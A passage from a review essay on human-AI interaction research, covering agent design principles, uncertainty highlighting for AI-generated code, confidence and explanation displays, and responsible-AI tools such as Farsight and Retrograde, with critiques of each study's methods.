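Following a guideline seems to have opened gaps more often than it closed them, but some of the gaps counted as new were mostly present without it. In the acronym survey, risk-averse people rated the reliability of the product that violated the guideline 0.63 points lower than risk-tolerant people did, which just missed statistical significance. For the product that followed the guideline, the difference was 0.82 points, which was significant, so Anderson and colleagues count this as a gap that appeared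 when the guideline was applied.

The number of comparisons is also a problem. Sixteen surveys, ten ratings, five styles and two versions of each product allow 1,600 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 80 would be significant by chance even if style made no difference. The researchers tested only differences of more than half a point, but in groups of about 30, a difference usually has to be that large to be significant anyway. They also calculated a correction for multiple tests, but their count of 112 includes differences that are not significant after it.

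The direction of the differences is more convincing. In 95 of the 112, the lower ratings came from people who were risk-averse, less confident, task-oriented, thorough or inclined to learn step by step. The ratings overlap, so these are not 95 independent results, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided split. Cautious users probably like these products less. About half of the women had at least three of these five traits, compared with about a third of the men, so a product that suits only confident tinkerers will tend to suit men better.

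In the explanation survey, risk-tolerant people often felt in control just from knowing that an explanation was available. Anderson and colleagues suggest that risk-averse people may have needed to read the explanation to feel in control.

### Fourteen principles for agents

The products that practitioners inspected in 2019 mostly recommended, sorted or displayed things. Zhu and colleagues argue that agents need additional principles because they remember users between sessions, carry out long tasks and sometimes become companions. They searched a large database of computing research for papers published since 2019 and found 106 that met their criteria. They coded these papers by type of agent, design choices and outcomes, which produced 15 themes. After trying the themes on real agents, they reduced them to 14 principles.

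Some of the principles, such as setting accurate expectations, resemble Microsoft's. Under the new ones, an agent should make clear from the start whether it is an assistant or a companion, remember users' goals and values as well as their past actions, and avoid encouraging unhealthy dependency. Designers should also put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because people can learn to work around errors that follow a pattern.

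Several studies support making an agent's intentions visible, but the principle that agent and user should share the work of repairing misunderstandings comes mainly from one study of chatbots. Users in that study preferred that they and the chatbot both adapt to each other's phrasing, rather than only one of them adapting.

Zhu and colleagues consider the objection that much of this research predates agents based on large language models. They reply that the principles reflect the relationship between people and agents, so they don't depend on the technology. This is persuasive for interruptions, because human attention hasn't changed, but less so for shared repair, because current agents understand most ways of phrasing a request and users have much less to learn.

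To demonstrate the principles, three of the researchers rated nine agents on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed), spending about an hour and a half on each. ChatGPT had the highest average, at 1.14, followed by Claude's chat version at 0.64 and the programming agent Claude Code at 0.43. Character.ai, a platform for companion characters, had the lowest, at −0.36. The principle of preventing dependency scored lowest among the principles, at −1.22.

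The researchers conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive or high-stakes settings follow the principles least. That fits Character.ai and Ash, a mental health agent that scored −0.20, but it fits less well with Consensus, a search engine for academic papers that came second to last at −0.31. The published grid has only one evaluator's rating for each agent and principle, so small differences between agents don't mean much. One principle, on adapting recovery to the type of failure, applied to only four of the nine agents, partly because it is hard to see how an agent recovers unless it fails.

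Zhu and colleagues' evaluation is a weaker test than the 2019 study. Their evaluators had helped to write the principles, so the ratings can't show whether an ordinary product team would understand them. The 49 practitioners in the 2019 study were new to the guidelines, and their mistakes led to clearer wording. However, Zhu and colleagues' 14 principles rest on published studies of people interacting with agents, whereas the 2019 set drew partly on press articles and companies' own advice. Zhu and colleagues also suggest how to measure some of their principles. For shared control, a tester could check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect what an agent does.

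### What business users say they want

Researchers at the business software company SAP instead asked prospective users which principles matter most. Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026), in *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction*, began with a one-hour workshop in which people familiar with agents listed what makes a good interaction. They combined the results with ideas from seven publications to get eight principles, each with several specific criteria. Participants in a workshop then ranked the principles on paper, and the researchers interviewed 12 professionals about the reasons for such rankings.

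Human control came first, with 65% of participants placing it among their top three principles. Reliability and safety followed with 60%, then data privacy and awareness of context with 45% each. Transparency and integration with other business software each got 40%, while only 15% chose having the agent act as a collaborative partner. Responsiveness and ease of use came last. The percentages given here add up to more than 300%, so some participants may have chosen more than three principles.

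The criteria are more useful to a designer than the ranking. Nearly all participants (95%) wanted a person to confirm any critical business decision before the agent acted on it. Interviewees' examples of critical decisions included spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier and anything that affects employees. A team could quickly turn the spending limit into a requirement. However, only 40% of participants insisted that a human should always be accountable for what an agent does, so many people seem to want to approve decisions without being held responsible for them.

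Interviewees also explained that their need for transparency depends on the situation, which the ranking alone would not have shown. They cared about explanations for complex problems but much less for simple transactions, and experienced users preferred speed.

Paimann and colleagues describe their framework as validated, but they mostly showed that people consider its principles important. Their study included users, unlike the 2019 study and Zhu and colleagues' work, and took place in a business setting, but participants ranked ideas on paper. Li and colleagues' participants at least compared two imaginary products, one that followed a guideline and one that didn't. None of these studies gave people a working agent with and without a particular feature and measured what they got done.

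Ease of use ranked last of the eight principles, yet the interviews indicated that people would abandon a slow or clumsy agent however good its output was. A team that allocated its budget by the ranking could therefore be misled into building an agent with excellent controls that people soon stop using.

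## Highlighting uncertain code: when transparency saved time and when it did not

AI-written code often looks right when it isn't. A transparency feature can highlight the parts most likely to be wrong, so that programmers know where to look. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of choosing which parts to highlight. They timed programmers using each one and compared the results with times for unhighlighted code.

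### Two meanings of "uncertain"

A code model writes one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, such as a word, a symbol or part of a name. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one. The first signal is the probability of the token it picked, called the generation probability. Using this signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated it.

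The second signal is the chance that a programmer will change or delete the token. The code model doesn't calculate this, so a separate "edit model" has to learn to predict it from how programmers edited earlier code.

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that counts the orders worth $100 or more, and the model writes:

```python
def count_large(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
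        if order > 100:
            total += 1
    return total
```

There is one mistake. An order of exactly $100 should count, so `>` should be `>=`. The two signals might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Token | Generation probability | Earlier programmers who changed it | Which method shades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` in the second line | 0.30 | 0 of 6 | Generation probability |
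| `>` | 0.90 | 5 of 6 | Predicted edits |
| `return` | 0.98 | 0 of 6 | Neither |

The variable could just as well have been called `count`, `result` or `n`. The probability is split among these names, so whichever one the model picks gets a low probability even though nothing is wrong with it, while the incorrect `>` gets a high one. Generation probability depends on how many other ways the model might have continued, and in code many of those are equally good.

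### Thirty programmers and three short tasks

Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, wrote one solution to each of three short Python problems, and every solution contained mistakes. One problem was to write a number in base 7, and Codex's code added an extra zero to every answer. Thirty employees of a large American technology company each corrected all three solutions, using a different kind of display for each. The order and the pairing of displays with solutions were random. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run tests whenever they liked.

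The edit model was very simple. Six other programmers had corrected each solution beforehand, and a token's edit probability was the share of them who had changed it. The researchers shaded the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. In the other display, they shaded tokens with a generation probability below about 0.69, which covered roughly the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Predicted edits |
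|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

People finished about a minute sooner with predicted edits than with probability highlights, a statistically significant difference. They were also about 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since it cut off far more people in the other two conditions. People also added significantly less code of their own with predicted edits than with no highlights. Tests passed and rankings did not differ significantly.

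Programmers would have changed many of the tokens that the edit model picked even without shading, so the researchers compared how often people changed the same tokens with and without it. People changed 47% of them when they were unshaded and 65% when they were shaded. For tokens with low generation probability, the figures were 23% and 26%, so shading made little difference. One participant said of this shading, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

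Participants seem to have ranked the tools more by the quality of the code than by the highlights. One participant put the tool with predicted edits last "by a long shot" and preferred one that had produced working Python, but the difference was in the task. This is one reason to be wary of ratings.

The study tested predicted edits under best-case conditions, because the highlights came from people who had already solved the same three problems. Participants still passed only half the tests. The study shows that good highlights can save effort, but not that a company could produce them for code nobody has seen before. An edit model also learns only from the mistakes that programmers notice.

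Shading can't mark missing code. In the base 7 task, deleting the shaded zero made the code pass the tests but left one special case unhandled. Three of the nine people who saw predicted-edit highlights for this task submitted this incomplete code. A similar proportion did in the other conditions, but these three submitted it sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with probability highlights. Several participants said they assumed unshaded code was correct.

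The one-minute saving is specific to 2022, when Codex wrote these solutions. Codex used a keyword that doesn't exist in Python and forgot to capitalise `True`, errors that current models very rarely make. Their mistakes are more likely to be missing cases or misunderstandings of the request, which are harder to highlight. The difference between the two signals should last longer, because a model still has to choose among equally good names.

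### One guideline, two designs

Microsoft's design library includes both kinds of highlighting as examples of one guideline, "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". Its *Visual uncertainty highlighting* page presents the version with predicted edits, and its *Uncertainty highlighting* page presents the version with generation probabilities. If anything, generation probabilities are more transparent, since they come straight from the model, while predicted edits are information about programmers. But a programmer wants to know what needs changing, and only predicted edits helped with that. A team working from the guideline alone would probably choose generation probabilities because the model already produces them. Both pages warn that measures against overreliance (accepting wrong output) can backfire, and advise testing them with the product's actual users.

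Generation probabilities can still be useful. Microsoft's example is *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), in which participants used a search tool built on GPT-3.5 to choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. For one Toyota, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. Colour-coded highlights helped people spot wrong information substantially more often and make better decisions. The result probably differed because a car has only one correct figure for cargo space. If the model spreads its probability over several figures, most of them must be wrong, whereas several variable names can all be right. Users can also quickly look up a single doubtful figure.

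Later work on code has tried to find better signals. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) addresses how to score the uncertainty of a whole program. The usual method averages the uncertainty of all its tokens, but one wrong symbol can break a program. If 99 tokens have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one has 2.0, the average is 0.12, which hides the token that matters. The paper therefore concentrates on the most uncertain tokens. This alone could still pick out a harmless variable name, so the method also uses tests that the model writes.

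*HiLDe* (2025) starts from the finding that highlighting alone didn't help. It describes a coding tool that also accounts for how much the alternatives to a token would change the program's meaning, so a name like `total` should stay unshaded. The tool then explains those alternatives to the programmer. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants had shown little interest in alternatives for single tokens, because they could fix a token faster by typing. They were more interested in alternatives for whole lines or blocks.

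The closest successor to the edit model is described in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025). Gros and Devanbu collected AI-written programs together with small repairs that made them pass their tests, then trained a predictor on top of a small language model to estimate which lines would need changing. Their method therefore relies on the tests rather than on what programmers happen to notice. The predictor also worked on code from much larger models, with a skill score of about 0.2, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average edit rate and 1 is perfect. Its predictions are informative, but far less accurate than the 2022 highlights that saved a minute, which were close to an answer key.

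### Confidence displays in recent experiments

Programmers in the 2022 sessions also saw a design that gave a single score for all of the code, and they generally disliked it. One said there wasn't much difference between 90% and 80%. Chatbot designers often consider showing a score like this, which resembles the confidence figure EluciDebug gave for each message.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several versions on 5,151 American adults who use generative AI. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage or icons for the sources.

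Among participants who saw a confidence display, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The average ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so an uninformative label affected ratings as much as actual correctness did. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust.

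In interviews with eight other people, Warren and colleagues found that they understood "confidence" in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. For someone who reads it that way, a confidence display reduces checking even when its number is accurate.

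The experiment measured only opinions of a screenshot. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) also measured what people did. They gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of those answers were wrong. A quarter of participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one overall score, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on words the model had generated with low probability.

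None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Accuracy was 66% without uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with it. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67%, but this happened whether the AI was right or wrong, so there was no net benefit. Perhaps the unshaded words looked safe, as unshaded code did to some programmers. The diagram didn't increase agreement, but people who had it clicked on source links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without it, and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

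*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared word shading with a standing disclaimer and with advice that only implied its answer. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated numbers from images. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three measures reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when a warning makes people reject good advice along with bad.

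These experiments conflict on whether shading makes people more or less willing to accept an answer, but both of the recent ones suggest that it doesn't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong. The car search experiment is the exception, but its task had a single fact to check and a model error the researchers knew about in advance, which is probably the most favourable case for this design.

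### Explanations and sources

Showing people evidence has worked better than showing them the AI's confidence, provided the evidence isn't just the AI's own argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles; 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table are derived from the paper's reported averages.

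| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 30 | about 22 | about 24 | about 12 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 70 | about 6 | about 11 | about 1 |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so a team that measured only speed and accuracy would choose the explanations and then miss more than half of the errors. The paragraphs look like the best compromise here, though people did best with the full text when answers summarised several parts of an article.

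The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. An explanation that also gave the case against the answer might do less harm. The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 5% of its answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanations would lead to about 95% correct judgements and the paragraphs to 84%, because needless rejections would far outnumber missed errors. Whether the explanations would then be the better choice depends on how much harm a missed error does.

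*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for explanations. Its 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. Without sources, adding an explanation to a correct answer raised agreement from 67% to 78%. Explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers, while clickable sources lowered agreement with them. Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. For instance, one wrong answer said that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America.

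Sources only help people who open them, and checking an agent's answer may mean retracing a dozen steps. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built *HANSEL*, a display that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and searches. A user can then see, for example, that the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. Fourteen people each checked eight agent answers, half with HANSEL and half with ordinary source links. Both versions included a log of the agent's steps. When people reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with links. With links, they often repeated the agent's searches.

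Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% with links, which was not a significant difference in such a small group, but confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, people using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time. *PaperTrail* (2026) showed 26 people the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. They trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary display, but relied on it about as much.

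## Farsight and other tools that put responsible AI guidance into developers' work

Guidance on responsible AI usually sits in a document that developers have to remember to open. Several research teams have therefore built the guidance into the software people use to write prompts, sketch ideas or train models, so that they see it without having to look for it. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners still lack interventions tailored to their day-to-day work.

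Such a tool can be said to work if developers find it useful, if it helps them identify more harms or more important ones, or if it leads them to build a different product. Many studies measure how useful developers find the tool, fewer count or rate the harms they identify, and very few examine what they built.

### From a prompt to a tree of harms

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts for a language model. Many of them are not engineers, and few are trained to anticipate harm.

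The researchers began with a co-design study, in which future users comment on early designs and suggest their own. Ten Google employees each brought a prompt they had recently written. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. One engineer said they used compliance tools such as checklists only when they had to. The participants also gave each of 15 design ideas a score out of 5. They liked being able to edit the AI's suggested uses (4.2) and disliked a talking assistant (2.8) and a feed of the latest AI incidents (2.4).

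The finished tool has three parts, each requiring more attention than the one before. Suppose a teacher is writing a prompt for giving feedback on school essays.

1. An alert symbol stays on the screen. Whenever the teacher runs the prompt, Farsight turns it into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the lists for more than 3,000 news reports in a public database of AI incidents. The symbol shows how many reports are similar, and becomes more conspicuous as the number rises.
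2. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with up to 30 of these reports. Below them, a language model suggests ways people might use the application, sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, with one possible harm for each. For example, teachers might use it to comment on students' writing, and students might then feel that they aren't getting personal feedback.
3. Another click opens a tree diagram. It starts from a summary of the prompt and branches into uses, then the people each use affects, then the harms to those people. The teacher can edit or delete any entry, have the model generate new branches from the edited version, and rate how severe each harm is. They might add that checking the AI's comments could take longer than marking the essays.

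The symbol is the weakest part in principle, because similarity to past incidents is only a rough measure of risk. A dangerous application of a kind that no journalist has written about would barely trigger it.

### Longer lists of harms

The main study involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Working without help, each person first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an AI feature that summarises emails. They then did the same for a feature that detects toxic text, using one of three tools. The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each tool. Finally, everyone worked without a tool again, on a feature that summarises articles.

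| | What it contained | Average change in harms listed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Symbol, sidebar and tree | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | Symbol and sidebar | +3.00 |
| Existing guidance | A document with Microsoft's steps for anticipating harm and a list of 20 types of harm | −0.14 |

Both increases were statistically significant. Because people had no tool in the final task, they must have learned something and not just copied the AI's suggestions. People also listed about four more harms while using Farsight or Farsight Lite than while using the document, but this result is less impressive because their lists included harms that the AI had written and they had merely selected.

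The table contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that the full version was more effective than Farsight Lite on all measures. But the tree may have affected the kind of harm participants considered. After using the full version, more of them thought about people who never use the product, and about harms that lead to other harms. For instance, a company that screens job applicants with a biased toxicity detector might reject people unfairly and, as a result, miss its diversity goals.

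Seven specialists, including four of the paper's authors, rated the likelihood and severity of each harm without knowing which tool the participant had used. Neither rating changed significantly, but the specialists hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One harm, damage to journalists' reputations from a wrong summary, received likelihood scores of 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With so little agreement, the ratings could miss a real improvement or decline. The study is therefore good evidence that Farsight helps people list more harms, but it provides almost none about whether those harms are more likely or severe.

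People who tried both also rated Farsight significantly higher than the document for helpfulness and ease of use, which supports the claim about usefulness. But several participants were uneasy because Farsight showed them problems without solutions. One felt anxious about misuses they could do little to stop. Another warned that people have an "empathy quota", which a long list of harms might use up. The researchers later added links to safety resources.

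The researchers had supplied the features, so no participant's product changed. Some participants proposed remedies, such as letting people appeal when the toxicity detector removes their posts, and one said they would reconsider continuing with the feature. The teacher in the paper who abandons an essay tool after using Farsight is fictional.

The participants were also volunteers, many of them from mailing lists about AI, and they had 25 minutes set aside to think about harm. A developer with a deadline can choose not to click the symbol. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) suggests that tools of this kind may work better for developers who already care about responsible AI.

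### Finding incidents that apply

Participants rated the incident reports lower than Farsight's other features. For a maths tutor, the sidebar showed general articles about chatbots making things up, which some found irrelevant. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tries to fix this by comparing more than the text. It describes every product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field and the intended users. It gives each matching feature a learned weight, adds a weight for similar wording, and ranks 2,034 incidents by the total. It then suggests ways to reduce the risks, which Farsight's users had wanted.

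A language model chose these recommendations over those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons. This figure warrants some caution because the system had learned its weights from relevance scores that also came from a language model. The researchers checked only a sample of the comparisons against human opinion.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people familiar with AI to assess a product with RiskLens. The participants' diagrams and comments suggest that they considered a wider range of risks afterwards and used incidents more often to justify their views. They also pointed out missing features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, so the researchers added 13 more. The results give some support to the claim that people assess risks more thoroughly with the tool, but the study didn't measure whether anyone changed a product.

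### Twenty-two guidelines on cards

Farsight helps people imagine what could go wrong. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) is for developers who want to know what to do and what the law will require. The researchers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, drew 16 recommended actions from 17 research papers. Experts on technical standards compared these with eight international AI standards and added six more actions. The researchers then linked each of the resulting 22 guidelines to articles of the EU AI Act, to three phases of a project and to the roles responsible for it.

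For example, one guideline is to report how well a system performs across age, gender and ethnic groups. It applies to designers, engineers and managers in all three phases, and the Act's articles on data and transparency cover it. The guideline on environmental impact applies only to engineers and researchers. Sorting the guidelines this way helps people see which ones are their job, but it doesn't shorten the list much, since an engineer still gets 20 of the 22 during development.

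The tool shows each guideline on a card, and the user says whether they have already implemented it. If they have, they write down how. If not, they say whether they should do so later. The tool sorts the cards by these answers into "successfully implemented", "should be considered" and "inapplicable", and the user can download the results as a report. The tool doesn't verify the answers, so a report could show every guideline as implemented even if the system has serious flaws.

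Fourteen researchers, engineers, designers and managers tried the cards and Microsoft's AI fairness checklist, for up to 20 minutes each, with their own current projects in mind. On a standard usability questionnaire, the cards averaged 66 out of 100 and the checklist 44. Twelve participants thought the guidelines were valuable for learning about responsible AI, and ten said they suited their role.

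These results support only the claim about usefulness, and even that support is limited. The study compared an interactive tool with a plain web page, so the 22 points may be due more to the cards than to the guidelines on them. Some participants made plans, such as collecting data from more diverse groups, but the researchers didn't check whether they carried them out. Ten participants said the guidelines matched current regulation, but they were judging from excerpts and summaries, and few engineers could spot a missing legal duty that way.

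Links to legislation also need updating. Constantinides and colleagues worked from a draft of the AI Act with 85 articles, and the final version is longer and numbered differently. The duties of deployers, for instance, moved from Article 29 to Article 26.

### Weighing values before there is a product

A developer using Farsight has already decided what to build. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) wanted to help designers earlier, while they are still deciding what to build. Users of Google's guidebook had found that it supported this stage poorly.

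Their toolkit has a library of eight things AI can do, such as detecting or forecasting, and 24 cards. Each card covers a value, the questions it raises and the harms that could follow from neglecting it. Designers can choose two cards as the axes of a chart and place their ideas on it, which makes trade-offs hard to overlook. For example, an app that monitors students for stress might score well on well-being but badly on autonomy.

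In the first round, 30 designers watched videos of an early version. They rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Most didn't want to leave their usual design software for a separate website. Many also objected to sliders for scoring each value, and one asked what separated a 5 from a 6 on trust. The researchers removed the sliders, added the chart and moved everything into FigJam, a shared online whiteboard that many designers already use.

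Twelve other designers then used the new version for about 45 minutes to invent an AI product for students or city residents. All of them changed their ideas while using it. One had planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood. While using the chart, this designer began to wonder whether people who each saw a different neighbourhood were really living together, and added a feed that was the same for everyone.

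This study comes closer to showing a changed product than the studies of Farsight or the guideline cards, but only a sketch changed. The study also had no control group, and designers would normally revise their ideas over 45 minutes anyway. The instructions had also told them to centre values such as autonomy and inclusivity.

The researchers report that designers who saw the cards about harm within the first ten minutes made more major revisions than those who saw them later, an average of 3.26 compared with 1.84. But the early group had more time left to revise, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to see the cards early or late. No whole number of revisions divided among 11 or fewer people gives 3.26 or 1.84, so these averages either aren't based on simple counts or contain a mistake.

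### Experiments in which the models changed

The best evidence that a tool can change what people build comes from data scientists, whose trained models researchers can inspect. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) asked 51 data scientists to build a model that approves or refuses loans. Some saw notifications about fairness throughout the work, some only at the end, and some never.

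The notifications came from Retrograde, an extension to a popular program for data analysis. It warns users when their data contain a legally protected characteristic such as race, or another column that could stand in for it. It also shows whether a finished model performs worse for some groups. Data scientists often delete the column for race early on, which would otherwise make it impossible to check the model's results by race. Retrograde keeps track of every version of the data, so it can match the model's predictions to the deleted column.

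People who saw notifications throughout were far less likely than those who saw none to use characteristics such as race to make predictions, and their models' performance differed less between racial groups. The second result is more convincing because a model without a column for race can still infer race from other columns. People without notifications didn't calculate the same information, so they didn't know about the problems.

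Harrison and colleagues also found that people who had used Retrograde were more sceptical of their models and less comfortable deploying them. A company that judged the tool by how satisfied its data scientists were with their work might well have dropped it.

*Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* reports a similar experiment, in which 34 people had ten minutes to build a model from mortgage data. One group saw a notice whenever they selected a sensitive characteristic, and also saw charts explaining the finished model. They used fewer sensitive characteristics than the other group, and their models had much smaller gaps between demographic groups in the share of deserving applicants approved. Usability scores didn't differ significantly.

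In the most recent experiment, *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), twelve data scientists built models to predict credit risk and income. The researchers compared working without guidance to reading a short story about unfairness at the start and to using Aequitas, a toolkit that checks models for bias. The story and the toolkit both led to fairer models without making them less accurate. Aequitas improved fairness more but took more mental effort.

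With so few participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain. Surprisingly, though, a few sentences made a difference, even though McNamara and colleagues found no effect from a whole code of ethics. The story for the credit task was about bias in lending, which probably helped. Participants could also infer from the story what the researchers cared about, as they could from Retrograde's notifications, and people in an experiment tend to go along with that. At work, a manager's deadline may influence developers more than a story does.

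None of these models went into use, and the results may not carry over to Farsight. A data scientist who sees a warning about the column for race can delete it in seconds, and a researcher can measure the effect on the model. There is no such quick fix for students who feel that nobody has really read their essays. A company could test whether Farsight changes products by giving it to a random half of its teams and comparing the safeguards in what each half releases.

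## Three 2026 prototypes for design and research work, and what user ratings show

Farsight and Retrograde are for people who build AI systems, while three prototypes from 2026 bring transparency and control to people who use AI in other work. Two help beginners design app screens, and the third helps researchers check their claims against the literature. People liked all three. Only one team also measured how long the work took and how good it was, and it found that people using its tool took longer and their designs were no better.

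### LegoUI: approving a design one decision at a time

Someone who asks an AI tool for a blog in the style of a magazine gets a finished page that reflects many decisions they never made. If they dislike it, they can't easily tell whether the problem was their wording, how the model interpreted it or something the model added. *LegoUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows users these decisions before it produces the page.

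LegoUI first splits the request into items and links each one to the phrase it came from. A language model then adds items in four more stages: layout, interactions, relations between parts of the design, and style. The user can accept or reject each item or add new ones. LegoUI records whether each item came from the request, the model or the user, and later stages build on the items that remain. In the paper's example, a design student rejects a suggestion to give the logo strong contrast because her proposal is about the articles. She adds an item to make featured articles stand out. LegoUI can turn the current list into a web page at any point.

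These edits can change the result. One participant's first page had "Continue reading" links but no separate articles for them to open. The participant added an item for article pages and another for the links, and the next version included both. But a language model still has to interpret the list, so an edit doesn't have the guaranteed effect that dragging a bar had in EluciDebug.

The researchers report that LegoUI's first step, listing what a design request explicitly asks for, was over 95% accurate on 40 requests. This figure doesn't measure whether the model's own additions were sensible or whether the finished page followed the list.

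Fifteen people took part in the user study, 11 of them beginners with AI design tools. They first rated anonymous screens that LegoUI and four other tools had produced from the same three requests. LegoUI's screens averaged 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5 on qualities such as usability and trustworthiness. Claude's chat version came second, with averages of 3.7 to 4.2. LegoUI also received 23 of the 45 first-choice votes. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because the screens were anonymous, but participants saw only three from each tool, so a few lucky results could have made a large difference.

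Participants then worked with LegoUI, Claude and a commercial tool called Bolt. They rated LegoUI highest for control over editing, while Claude averaged 2.96 out of 5. Some of the questions were almost certain to favour LegoUI. One asked whether people could distinguish what they had specified from what the system had inferred. LegoUI's labels show exactly that, so a high score mostly confirms that people noticed the labels.

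The study reports no completion times or error counts. The stages clearly add work, and several participants gave high ratings for information overload. They also found it harder to judge interactions and relations than components such as buttons, because the text didn't show what would change on the page. Zhou and colleagues conclude that LegoUI moves some of the work earlier, which may prevent corrections later. Timing people from the first request to a page they were happy with would have shown whether this saves work overall. Two participants preferred Bolt, whose results they considered the most accurate and complete.

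### UI Remix: borrowing from apps with a visible source

Beginners may struggle to say what they want or to judge what they get. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) try to help with *UI Remix*, which shows them real examples. For transparency, it also shows who made each design and how popular it is, which the researchers expect will make people trust the design more.

In UI Remix, the user describes a screen in a chat, and the language model GPT-5 writes the code for it. The user can then search about 900 screenshots from 196 popular apps, for instance by typing "a stylish red reservation button". UI Remix shows the ten closest matches with each app's rating, download count and developer. The user picks one, optionally circles the part they like, and asks GPT-5 to apply it to the whole screen or a single element.

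The ratings and download counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe the whole app. A restaurant app may get a high rating for fast delivery even if its menu page is ugly. The collection also contains only popular apps, so the numbers probably don't help much in choosing between apps.

The study involved 24 people without expertise in designing mobile apps. Each designed a menu page for a hamburger restaurant and a page for a news app, using UI Remix for one and a version without the example gallery for the other. Both versions used the same language model. The first four rows of the table show participants' ratings out of 7.

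| | Without examples | UI Remix | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps me explore alternatives | 4.17 | 6.58 | Yes |
| Supports my design goals | 4.79 | 5.92 | Yes |
| Helps me revise designs effectively | 4.67 | 5.83 | Yes |
| I am satisfied with the final design | 5.33 | 5.96 | No |
| Average time, in minutes | 12.4 | 15.8 | Yes |
| Outside experts' ratings of appearance, layout and accuracy | No clear difference | No clear difference | No |

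The result for revising designs is weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, because UI Remix had the higher averages. An ordinary two-sided test would raise the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for exploring alternatives would stay significant under a two-sided test.

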